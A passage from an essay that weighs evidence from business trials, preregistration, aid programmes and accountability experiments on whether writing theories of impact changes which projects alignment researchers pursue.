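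Jan Brinckmann and colleagues combined 46 studies in *Should Entrepreneurs Plan or Just Storm the Castle?* (2010) and found that small firms that plan perform better on average. The association was weaker for new firms than for established ones, perhaps because a new firm has little information to plan with. Novelli and Spina's result from London is consistent with this. But nobody had assigned the founders in the 46 studies to plan or not to plan, and averaging studies doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

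Selection alone could make planning appear to have a large benefit. Suppose 80 percent of committed founders and 40 percent of half-hearted ones survive, whether or not they write a plan. In a group with 100 founders of each kind, 70 of the committed founders write a plan, but only 20 of the half-hearted ones do. Of the 90 founders with plans, 56 committed and 8 half-hearted ones survive, or 71 percent. Of the 110 without plans, 24 committed and 32 half-hearted ones survive, or 51 percent. The 20-point gap arises only because committed founders are more likely to write plans.

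Selection could also hide a benefit of planning. Banks and incubators tend to ask for plans from founders who need their help, while founders with savings and a few loyal customers can start without one. If the founders who need help have weaker businesses to begin with, plans could improve their chances and founders with and without plans would still do equally well. The same problem would affect a comparison between alignment researchers who write theories of impact and those who don't, because funders and training programmes decide who has to write one.

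### Researchers who record their plans first

Preregistration is closer to what Inkdome did, since scientists who publish their hypotheses first can't easily change the question after seeing the results. *A Survey on How Preregistration Affects the Research Workflow*, by Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022), surveyed 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work.

Most people who had tried preregistration thought that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They reported that it had improved their projects, for instance by making them think more carefully about their hypotheses, study design and analysis, but also that it had led to more stress and longer projects. People who hadn't tried it were less convinced that it was worth the trouble.

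These are changes to how researchers carried out a study. The survey didn't measure how many researchers dropped a study or chose a different one because they had to write the plan. Researchers usually preregister after choosing their question, much as MATS fellows write their research plan after choosing a project. People who have preregistered also tend to have already liked the idea, so the survey can't show how much their studies would have changed without preregistration.

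Preregistration could still help alignment researchers in a more limited way. If Turner had recorded in 2019 what would make him stop working on impact measures, he might have continued anyway, but he and his colleagues would have seen that he was changing the justification.

### What carries over to alignment

Alignment researchers can use Inkdome's method on any assumption about people or models that exist today. The two researchers with the invented probe could agree to interview ten security teams and stop if fewer than six would install it. They could set a similar threshold for the comparison with a code reader. DeepMind's proxy tasks are the closest equivalent in alignment to these market tests.

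But a founder also gets feedback that doesn't depend on her theory. If she has misunderstood her customers, they don't buy, and she finds out within months. The probe, by contrast, could pass every test on current models and still be useless against a future model that plants flaws differently. If no disaster happens, the researchers won't know whether the probe prevented one, something else did, or the model was never going to plant flaws. If a disaster does happen, they will find out too late for it to help them choose a project.

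For this reason, writing a theory of impact could make alignment researchers raise their threshold for continuing projects and drop more of them, as the founders did, without bringing the same benefit. Sales give founders some indication of whether they kept the right projects, but alignment researchers might drop the most valuable project in the field because it failed on a poorly chosen proxy, and never find out. This danger is greatest for early, speculative work, for which nobody has a good proxy yet, and the London trial suggests that the method may work worst for people with undeveloped ideas.

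The founders also had more time and freedom than most new alignment researchers. The Tanzanian courses took 24 hours over about three months, and founders went back to their customers between sessions. A MATS research plan takes a day at most. A founder can usually close her company when a test fails, whereas a fellow usually has to persuade a mentor before dropping a project.

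## Have theories of change altered programmes in aid, health and applied research?

Unlike founders, people in aid, public health and applied research may wait years to find out whether they did any good, and the result depends heavily on governments, partners and luck. This makes their work closer to alignment research, and many of them took up theories of change before alignment researchers did. They can point to a few programmes that changed direction after adopting one. But the evidence is much weaker than in the business trials, because most of it comes from people describing their own programmes, and they rarely had a similar programme without a theory to compare with.

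### A cotton programme that became less about cotton

The clearest example is in Mali, where Comic Relief, a British charity that funds anti-poverty work, gave Oxfam a five-year grant in 2007 to support cotton farming. Two Oxfam staff took two weeks' training in theories of change, then worked one out with the programme's partners. James (2011) reports in *Theory of Change Review* that Oxfam made three large changes as a result. It decided that its assumption of enough rain for all five years was unrealistic, and added work on adapting to climate change. It had planned to help women get access to land, and now also considered the land's quality and whether the women could keep it. A year into the programme, it reviewed the theory and shifted from improving cotton production to helping farmers find other sources of income and run their farms more like businesses.

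This programme was redirected, and the case does well on the tests of order and content. But Oxfam had already written down the rainfall assumption in its logical framework, or logframe, a summary table of aims, activities, indicators and assumptions that many aid funders require. Staff acted on the assumption only when they discussed it in depth with their partners, so the discussion seems to have mattered more than writing it down. The shift away from cotton also came after a year's work with farmers, who might well have told Oxfam the same thing even if it had not used a theory of change.

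James describes a similar change at Prajaak, an organisation in Calcutta that works with children living around railway stations. Its director closed it for eight days so that 25 staff could discuss how children's lives change. They concluded that they had neglected the children's mental health and needed to do more in the places the children came from, as well as on the platforms. Prajaak refocused its strategy and reorganised people's jobs, and far fewer staff left afterwards. However, eight days of open argument would change most organisations, even without a diagram at the end.

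James interviewed 32 people, including Comic Relief's staff, organisations it funded, consultants and academics, and read guidelines and reports. Comic Relief commissioned the study, and its grantees had an obvious reason to speak well of an exercise the charity had encouraged. These two cases also can't show how often programmes changed, because James collected experiences and didn't follow a fixed group of programmes to count how many did.

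### Roads in Congo, and 62 papers on public health

The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) commissioned a similar study soon afterwards. Vogel's (2012) *Review of the use of ‘Theory of Change’ in international development* drew on 40 interviews at 25 organisations: nine donor agencies, seven international charities, and nine research and training bodies. Some were recommended to her and others volunteered, so the sample probably favoured enthusiasts. The organisations hoped for benefits such as clearer programmes, better evaluations and easier relations with partners, but Vogel thought it was too early to tell whether they were getting them.

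In one of her examples, a theory of change affected a programme's design. Earlier programmes in the Democratic Republic of Congo had built roads, but it was very unclear whether the roads had led to any development. DFID's team there asked what else had to happen for a new roads programme to succeed. It concluded that a road gives people confidence after a war, but that this lasts only if other improvements follow and somebody maintains the road. Better access would also increase the timber trade. The team tied the programme to DFID's other work in the country and to a UN plan for stabilising the east. It also added continuing research so it could adjust the programme as conditions changed.

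The plan was still to build roads. The team had also started by admitting that the earlier programmes hadn't fully worked, and careful planners might have added research for that reason alone.

DFID had made this kind of analysis a standard part of planning a new programme, so its success here counts against the strong feeling among Vogel's interviewees that compulsory theories turn into paperwork. It may have worked because the team was answering its own question before it had settled the design. A charity applying for a grant, by contrast, is usually writing for a funder who has not yet decided whether to award the money.

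Public health has more papers, but they too give little detail. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, a systematic review by Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016), found 62 papers. Forty-nine described using a theory to evaluate an intervention, while only 18 described using one to develop it. Even those 18 may not be cases where a theory changed a programme, since a team may use a theory to design what it would have designed anyway.

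### Drawn once and never revised

Many of the organisations James heard about never reviewed their theory after the first workshop. That limits how useful the theory is, because most of the evidence that an assumption is false appears once the work is under way.

In 2007 Hivos, a Dutch funder with about 800 partner organisations, began running theory-of-change workshops for partners in several regions. Most participants were very positive at first, but very few continued the process, even when Hivos offered them money and a consultant. Some thought it was just another kind of logframe, and others feared extra work because their other funders still wanted logframes. A survey on the last day of a workshop would have recorded the enthusiasm but missed the lack of follow-through. Hivos later let partners apply for a longer process, and the response in South America was enthusiastic, though this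 may only mean that the partners who liked the idea were the ones who applied.

Grant contracts partly explain this. Vogel's interviewees complained that logframes are hard to change once funders write them into contracts. An organisation that discovers halfway through a programme that an assumption is false may still have to deliver what it promised because of it.

Habit is also part of the explanation. When two consultants helped an African charity for street children develop a theory of change, the staff identified six factors that influence change in a child's life. As soon as they turned to strategy, they went back to describing their existing activities, and the consultants had to steer them back to the six factors. At one of Comic Relief's own workshops, people who ran sports projects recognised that sport was only a small part of how change happens. Some of them were demoralised because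 the exercise had shaken their reason for existing, which is uncomfortable to put in writing for the charity that funds them.

The written theory may not be the one people work by. Comic Relief once held a meeting at which two African partners formed one group to discuss how change happens, and their British counterpart and Comic Relief formed another. Three of the five beliefs the African partners reported were missing from the theory and project documents Comic Relief had already received. Updating those documents on schedule would have done little for the programme.

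Craig Valters studied the use of theories of change with The Asia Foundation, a development organisation, and reached a similar view in *Theories of Change in International Development* (2014). He thought the approach could create room for critical reflection, but only with a much broader commitment to learning. In a 2015 paper, he advised organisations to treat a theory as a compass rather than a map.

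The people James and Vogel interviewed said that revision happens when it is scheduled and somebody can act on the result. Oxfam's review in Mali came one year into a five-year grant. Comic Relief began asking grantees to say in their annual reports whether what they had learned had confirmed or changed their approach. Duncan Green, Oxfam's head of research, suggested "circuit-breaker" reviews, at which a programme decides whether to end, amend or expand its work. Irish Aid, the Irish government's aid programme, asked charities first for the reasoning behind their plans and only later for detailed targets, and deliberately didn't ask for a diagram.

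Timing matters too. One of James's interviewees had found it harder for an organisation to think openly about its theory once a project was well under way, and a MATS fellow in week five is in roughly that position. This advice is all sensible, but it comes from practitioners' experience. Showing that programmes which follow it change course more often, or for better reasons, would require comparing them with programmes that don't.

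### Agricultural research with money that can move

Applied research is the closest counterpart to alignment in this literature, because its researchers depend on other people to use the knowledge they produce. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has had its research programmes write theories of change. In the theory for a programme on water and food, the intended users of the research first gain knowledge and skills or change their attitudes. They then discuss the new knowledge with others and adapt it, and only then change what they do. Researchers can look for signs of each step long before they can measure the final benefit.

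Boru Douthwaite, who worked on the programme, told Vogel that it planned as if simple cause and effect would hold, then regularly challenged the plan with what it had learned. If there was a good reason to depart from the plan, the programme could redirect funds, both within the programme and within a project. An alignment funder could likewise move the second half of the invented probe's grant elsewhere if no security team wanted to install the probe.

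Douthwaite described a general policy, but no particular decision. To credit the theory with a change in the programme's portfolio, an outsider would need to know which project lost its funding, which assumption had failed, and what was happening to the budget at the time. CGIAR was reorganising its research into new programmes during these years, and the water and food programme ended in 2013. A project could therefore have lost its funding because of the reorganisation, even if its theory was sound.

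### Checking the theory after the research is finished

Evaluators can also use a theory of change to check whether finished research did what it was meant to do. In *Evaluating and improving the contributions of university research to social innovation*, Belcher, Claus and colleagues (2021) tried this with three doctoral projects at Royal Roads University in Canada.

They first held a workshop with each researcher to draw the project's theory of change, including who was supposed to do what differently because of the research. They treated the steps as hypotheses and looked for evidence in documents, interviews and, for two projects, surveys. For each change they found, they considered what else could have caused it and asked people who knew the project whether it would have happened anyway.

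| Project | Evidence | Did the researcher plan with an explicit theory? | Outcomes intended by the end of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| How young people in Uganda can take part in truth-telling after a war | 24 documents, 19 interviews, survey of 35 participants | Yes | All achieved |
| How recipients in Tanzania experience private aid | 21 documents, 23 interviews | No, only implicit ideas | Most achieved |
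| Sanitation in the Niger Delta | 7 documents, 15 interviews, survey of 42 professionals | No, only implicit ideas | All achieved at least in part |

The sanitation project is the best example of what such a check can find. The researcher was a manager at PIND, a development organisation in the Niger Delta, and passed on the project's findings to colleagues there. PIND stopped concentrating on water and sanitation after the researcher left, though a WhatsApp group that the researcher had set up for local practitioners was still in use. Much of the route to impact had depended on one person staying in one job, even though it looks unusually safe to do research inside an organisation that can use it. The equivalent in alignment would be a probe that a company runs only for as long as its inventor works there. A researcher who had seen that happen might choose the next project differently.

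When the theory is drawn afterwards, researchers may remember having intended whatever happened. The evaluators could check these memories against old proposals, but only where the proposals were specific enough. The results also depend on how the evaluators count outcomes. They say the sanitation project achieved all its intended outcomes at least in part, yet they list its intended effects on local government as not achieved, perhaps because they expected those to take longer.

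Belcher and colleagues conclude that an explicit theory "has proven to be a key ingredient" of research that brings about change, but their evidence for this is one project. The Ugandan study did best and was the only one planned with an explicit theory. Its researcher also let the young people share in decisions and chose partners who were likely to value the work, and either could explain the result. The team also found that projects which scored higher on a checklist of 27 features of good research had stronger outcomes, but one of those features is having had a significant outcome, so some correlation was inevitable. Belcher teaches in the doctoral programme that all three researchers attended.

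Even a much larger study of this kind would mainly show whether the research had any effect in the world, rather than whether the theory had changed the research. The Ugandan researcher used the theory to plan activities, but the evaluators don't claim that it led to the choice of subject.

They also point out that a single project in a complicated setting has no counterfactual, meaning a version of events without the project. Hivos was better placed than they were because it had about 800 partners. It could have drawn lots for places at its first workshops, then counted how many organisations with and without places dropped or redirected a programme over the next two years.

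## Is the writing mostly performative?

Most of the organisations at Hivos's workshops liked working on a theory of change, but very few continued with it afterwards. A sceptic would expect this, because they think writing about impact is performative, meaning that people do it to satisfy funders, reviewers or colleagues and then carry on with what they were going to do anyway.

Compulsory impact statements in grant applications are largely performative. Writing is much less so when people do it for their own use or have to test what they wrote. But "it's all performative" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may count against another.

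### For show, too late or redundant

Some sceptics think the writing is for show, and that researchers write what funders want to read but make their real decisions separately. If so, we should expect that nobody drops or redirects a project because of what they wrote, and that people stop writing theories of impact when nobody asks for them. A private theory of impact that changed somebody's project would be a counterexample.

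Others call the writing performative because they think it comes too late. A researcher picks a project because it interests her or her supervisor suggested it, and by the time she writes the theory, she can only defend her choice. Even if this complaint is right, writing the theory earlier might change what she works on. The complaint would be wrong if researchers who wrote a theory after choosing a project often dropped the project because of what they had written.

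Gloor's main doubt in Aird's thread was that a written theory of impact is redundant, because good researchers have already done the thinking. If so, experienced researchers who are required to write one should choose the same projects as similar researchers who aren't. Gloor would be wrong if experienced researchers regularly discovered, while writing, that their project depended on a false assumption.

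Only the complaint that memos are written for show is strictly about performance, since a memo that nobody else sees can still be late or redundant. It also conflicts with the complaint about redundancy, because a memo written for show leaves out the researcher's real reasons and so can't be repeating them.

### Why keep a document that nobody uses?

The classic explanation comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Earlier researchers had found a wide gap between organisations' official plans and what their staff did, which was puzzling if plans exist to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations adopt plans, departments and procedures because other people regard them as proper. Having them brings money and legitimacy, whether or not they improve the work.

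How far this goes depends on how easily outsiders can judge the results. A factory that makes bad products loses its customers. Schools, government departments and research units produce things that are hard to appraise, so outsiders check whether they follow the right procedures instead. Following those procedures can get in the way of the work, so organisations often "decouple" the two by keeping the official structure and letting staff work around it. They also keep their goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and treat inspection as a formality.

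Alignment research fits this description unusually well. A funder can't observe whether the invented probe prevented a disaster, but it can easily see whether the application contains a clear theory of impact. If the funder checked two years later and found that half the theory's assumptions had failed, both sides would be embarrassed. Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to avoid such checks too, with boards and accrediting agencies tending to accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

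Meyer and Rowan call the good faith that people show in such organisations "in no way fraudulent", and take no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Their paper presents a theory with examples and ends by proposing studies that could test it. So it explains how impact statements could become ceremonial, but doesn't show that they have.

Martha Feldman and James March made a similar argument about information in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They write that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them", and that they act first and get the information they requested later (quoted in *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a 2012 blog post by Eight to Late about the paper). Feldman and March thought this was understandable, because a manager with a thick file looks competent and can show that he considered everything if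 the decision goes wrong.

People also supply information to win arguments, and a sensible reader then discounts all of it. This could have happened with British impact statements, because a reviewer who knows that some applicants invent their stories has little reason to base decisions on the statements.

However, an unread document may still be useful. Organisations collect some information, such as timesheets, only so that they can notice when something has gone wrong. A funder might file a theory of impact and not read it until the researchers ask for more money. Before then, an outsider couldn't tell whether the document was just a formality.

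### An experiment on writing before and after taking a position

Psychologists have tested something close to the complaint that late writing can only defend a choice, in research on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think more self-critically if they learn about the audience before they commit themselves and don't know its views. People who learn about the audience afterwards put more effort into defending themselves.

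One of the experiments behind this view varied when people wrote. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, University of California tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze, and capital punishment. They promised two groups complete confidentiality. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some expected a liberal, and some expected a conservative.

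Half the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on rating scales. The other half marked their position first. Two trained scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Writing only that capital punishment is barbaric would get a 1, while writing that some crimes seem to deserve death but that courts make mistakes would get a 3.

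| Average score | No listener | Listener's views unknown | Liberal listener | Conservative listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, if they wrote before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Complexity, if they wrote afterwards | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Position (higher is more liberal), if they wrote before | 4.80 | 4.68 | 5.49 | 4.37 |
| Position, if they wrote afterwards | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.71 | 4.67 |

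A listener whose views people didn't know raised the complexity of their thoughts by about half a point if they wrote before taking a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point if they had already taken one. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. The drop with a conservative listener is less certain, because the researchers report a p-value of 0.05 but a two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.10. People who knew the listener's views moved their own position towards those views if they wrote first, but hardly moved if they had already taken a position.

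When nobody would hear their views, it made no real difference whether people wrote before or after taking a position. The researchers had expected taking a position to simplify people's thinking even in private, but it didn't. So writing early seems to make people self-critical, and writing late seems to make them defensive, only when they expect somebody to question them.

The group with the most complex thoughts ended up with almost the same average position as the group with no listener, 4.68 against 4.80. Individuals may have changed their minds in both directions, but the clear shifts came from people who could guess what their listener wanted to hear. This is discouraging for a theory of impact, because it suggests that an audience can improve people's reasoning or change their conclusions without doing both.

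All the participants wrote something, so the experiment doesn't compare writing with not writing. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, well short of the score for clearly seeing two sides of an issue, and a complex view of capital punishment isn't necessarily a better one.

Participants in the experiment who expected to face a listener were more nervous than the others, but they also reported having more fun (an average of 3.93 against 3.15 on a seven-point scale). The 3.93 average includes the people whose thoughts had become simpler. An organisation that asks participants whether they enjoyed such an exercise therefore learns little about whether it made them more self-critical. This is relevant to all the testimony from people who found writing a theory of impact worthwhile.

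### Does the result hold outside the laboratory?

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 211 studies of accountability from 2016 or earlier, containing 266 experiments. Tetlock and colleagues cite several of the earlier studies, in which accountability made people less overconfident or less attached to their first impressions. This fits the result for people who wrote before taking a position.

In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, which was similar to their own job. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Managers who had to answer for their decisions didn't always stress the most accurate information, and sometimes stressed what would be acceptable to the people they answered to. People in an agency usually have a good idea of what their bosses and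 clients want, so they were probably more like the participants who knew their listener's politics, and the result isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. But the study suggests that an audience with unknown views may be rare at work.

In a 2017 interview on the news site Government Executive, Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve people's judgement. He said it can help only when people respect the audience they answer to, don't know its views, and don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

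### A grant application, a mid-project plan and a private memo

Spending five minutes on tuition fees is very different from spending a year on research, so what follows is informed guesswork. Suppose the two researchers with the invented probe are applying for a grant. If they haven't chosen a project and the funder has published its priorities, they are like the participants who wrote first for a listener whose views they knew, and they will probably drift towards what the funder likes. This could change what they work on, so the writing wouldn't be performative in the strict sense, but the change would come from the funder's preferences rather than any analysis of impact. If they have already settled on the probe, they will probably defend it.

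Applicants who already agree with the funder may question themselves least. Among the people who expected a liberal listener, the more liberal ones tended to write simpler thoughts. The correlation was modest, though, and there was no similar correlation among people who expected a conservative listener.

MATS fellows write their plans halfway through a project, after they have committed to it. A fellow may not know her graders' opinions, but that doesn't help much, because a listener with unknown views made committed people less self-critical. Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A fellow who needs a good grade to stay in the programme is in a rather similar position. She may think more freely about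 her next project, which she hasn't committed to yet.

Researchers writing a private memo have nobody to please or argue with, so they can be honest. But the experiment gives no reason to expect them to be more self-critical than usual, however early they write. They would do better to arrange, before choosing a project, to show the memo to somebody they respect whose opinion they can't guess. That may be difficult in a field as small as alignment, where most senior people have published their opinions. The head of a company's security team might be a better reader than another interpretability researcher.

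### The predictions and the evidence

In the table, "fits" means only that the evidence is what somebody with that complaint would have expected.

| Evidence | The text is for show | The text comes too late | The text is redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's pivot | No sign of it | Against: the arguments came early and still did little | Mixed: colleagues had made the points, but the team hadn't accepted them |
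| MIRI's 2017 programme | No sign of it | Against: the 2018 account came before the decision | Fits: MIRI already believed in the deadline |
| Ought's theory of change | Partly fits: it explained a product to doubtful readers | Fits | Can't tell |
| AISI's safety case sketch | Against, if grantees work on the listed gaps | Against, for outside researchers | Fits the debate proof, unknown for grantees |
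| Researchers' own accounts | Against: Gloor kept his analysis private | Fits Tan, Critch and Turner, but not Gloor | Mixed |
| MATS research plans | Partly fits: some fellows neglected them when little was at stake | Fits, but there is no count of changed projects | Can't tell |
| British impact statements | Fits | Fits | Fits applied researchers |
| NeurIPS impact statements | Can't tell | Fits | Can't tell |
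| Stanford's review | Against | Mixed: designs changed, topics didn't | Against: the panel raised new concerns |
| Trials with founders | Against | Against: founders already had an idea | Against, though founders also ran tests |
| Swedish business plans | Fits | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Aid programmes | Mixed: Oxfam changed course, most Hivos partners stopped | Against: Oxfam changed course a year in | Partly fits: Oxfam had already listed the rainfall assumption |

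The complaint that the writing is performative holds up best where money depends on a text that nobody goes back to, as with British impact statements and the business plans that Swedish founders rarely reread. It fits the trials with founders poorly. Meyer and Rowan's theory helps to explain why, because a founder whose customers don't buy gains little from a plan that only looks good. Alignment researchers have no such customers, so writing for show should be a greater danger in alignment than in business. Even so, people in fields where results are hard to measure sometimes write for their own use. Gloor, who was trying to influence the suffering of future people and animals, made his heat map without a funder asking for it.

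Most of the alignment documents did come after the decisions they explain, but writing that comes late can do more than defend a decision already made. The founders in the European trials had already chosen their ideas, and the course still led more of them to close their ventures. Unlike Turner and most MATS fellows, Inkdome's founders had agreed in advance on a result that would make them stop.

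For experienced alignment researchers, the complaint that writing down a theory of impact is redundant is the hardest to reject, because nobody has compared the projects of those who write one with the projects of similar researchers who don't. MIRI's staff hardly needed to write down that they were working against a deadline. But the complaint depends on good researchers having already examined their assumptions, and the DeepMind team went months without testing whether better SAE scores meant more useful SAEs. Experts can therefore overlook an assumption that their whole project depends on, and writing could help them notice it, although it didn't in DeepMind's case.

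Writing down a theory of impact is least likely to be redundant for beginners, who have had little time to think about impact. They are also the people MATS requires to write one.

### Can writing for an audience still help?

Advocates can reply that writing for somebody else may still improve the writer's thinking. Max Daniel, who defended planning against Gloor, thinks organisations should usually publish their plans because leaders then put more effort into them. He accepts that publishing also tempts leaders to write plans that merely sound defensible, but thinks the benefit is larger.

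Turner's public list of objections to impact measures supports part of this reply. He was remarkably self-critical, although the experiment suggests he should have been defensive, since he had already committed himself and was writing for his colleagues. He may have managed this because he had promised not to argue with the answers he got, which relieved him of the pressure to justify himself that Tetlock warns about. The audience may well have improved his thinking, but it didn't change his choice of project, which he continued for about three more years.

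Meyer and Rowan's account suggests a different benefit. They thought that people who publicly commit to an organisation's official story also commit to making things work behind the scenes. A researcher who has promised a funder that a security team will use the probe may try harder to find such a team. But according to Watermeyer's contacts, British grant holders who had made similar promises often spent the impact money on other things. Even a researcher who does try harder is still working on the probe, so the promise has not changed what they work on.

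A published plan also lets others point out a bad assumption its author missed. Segerie did this with Nanda's list, and the DeepMind team then did more of the work he had criticised. MIRI and Ought published their reasoning, received serious objections and also carried on. By the time critics can read a plan, its author has usually committed to it, and the experiment suggests that people in that position mostly look for reasons they are right.

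Published criticism may have more effect on people who haven't yet committed to a research area. A student who read Segerie's essay in 2023 could have decided against interpretability without telling anyone why, and her decision wouldn't appear in any team's record.
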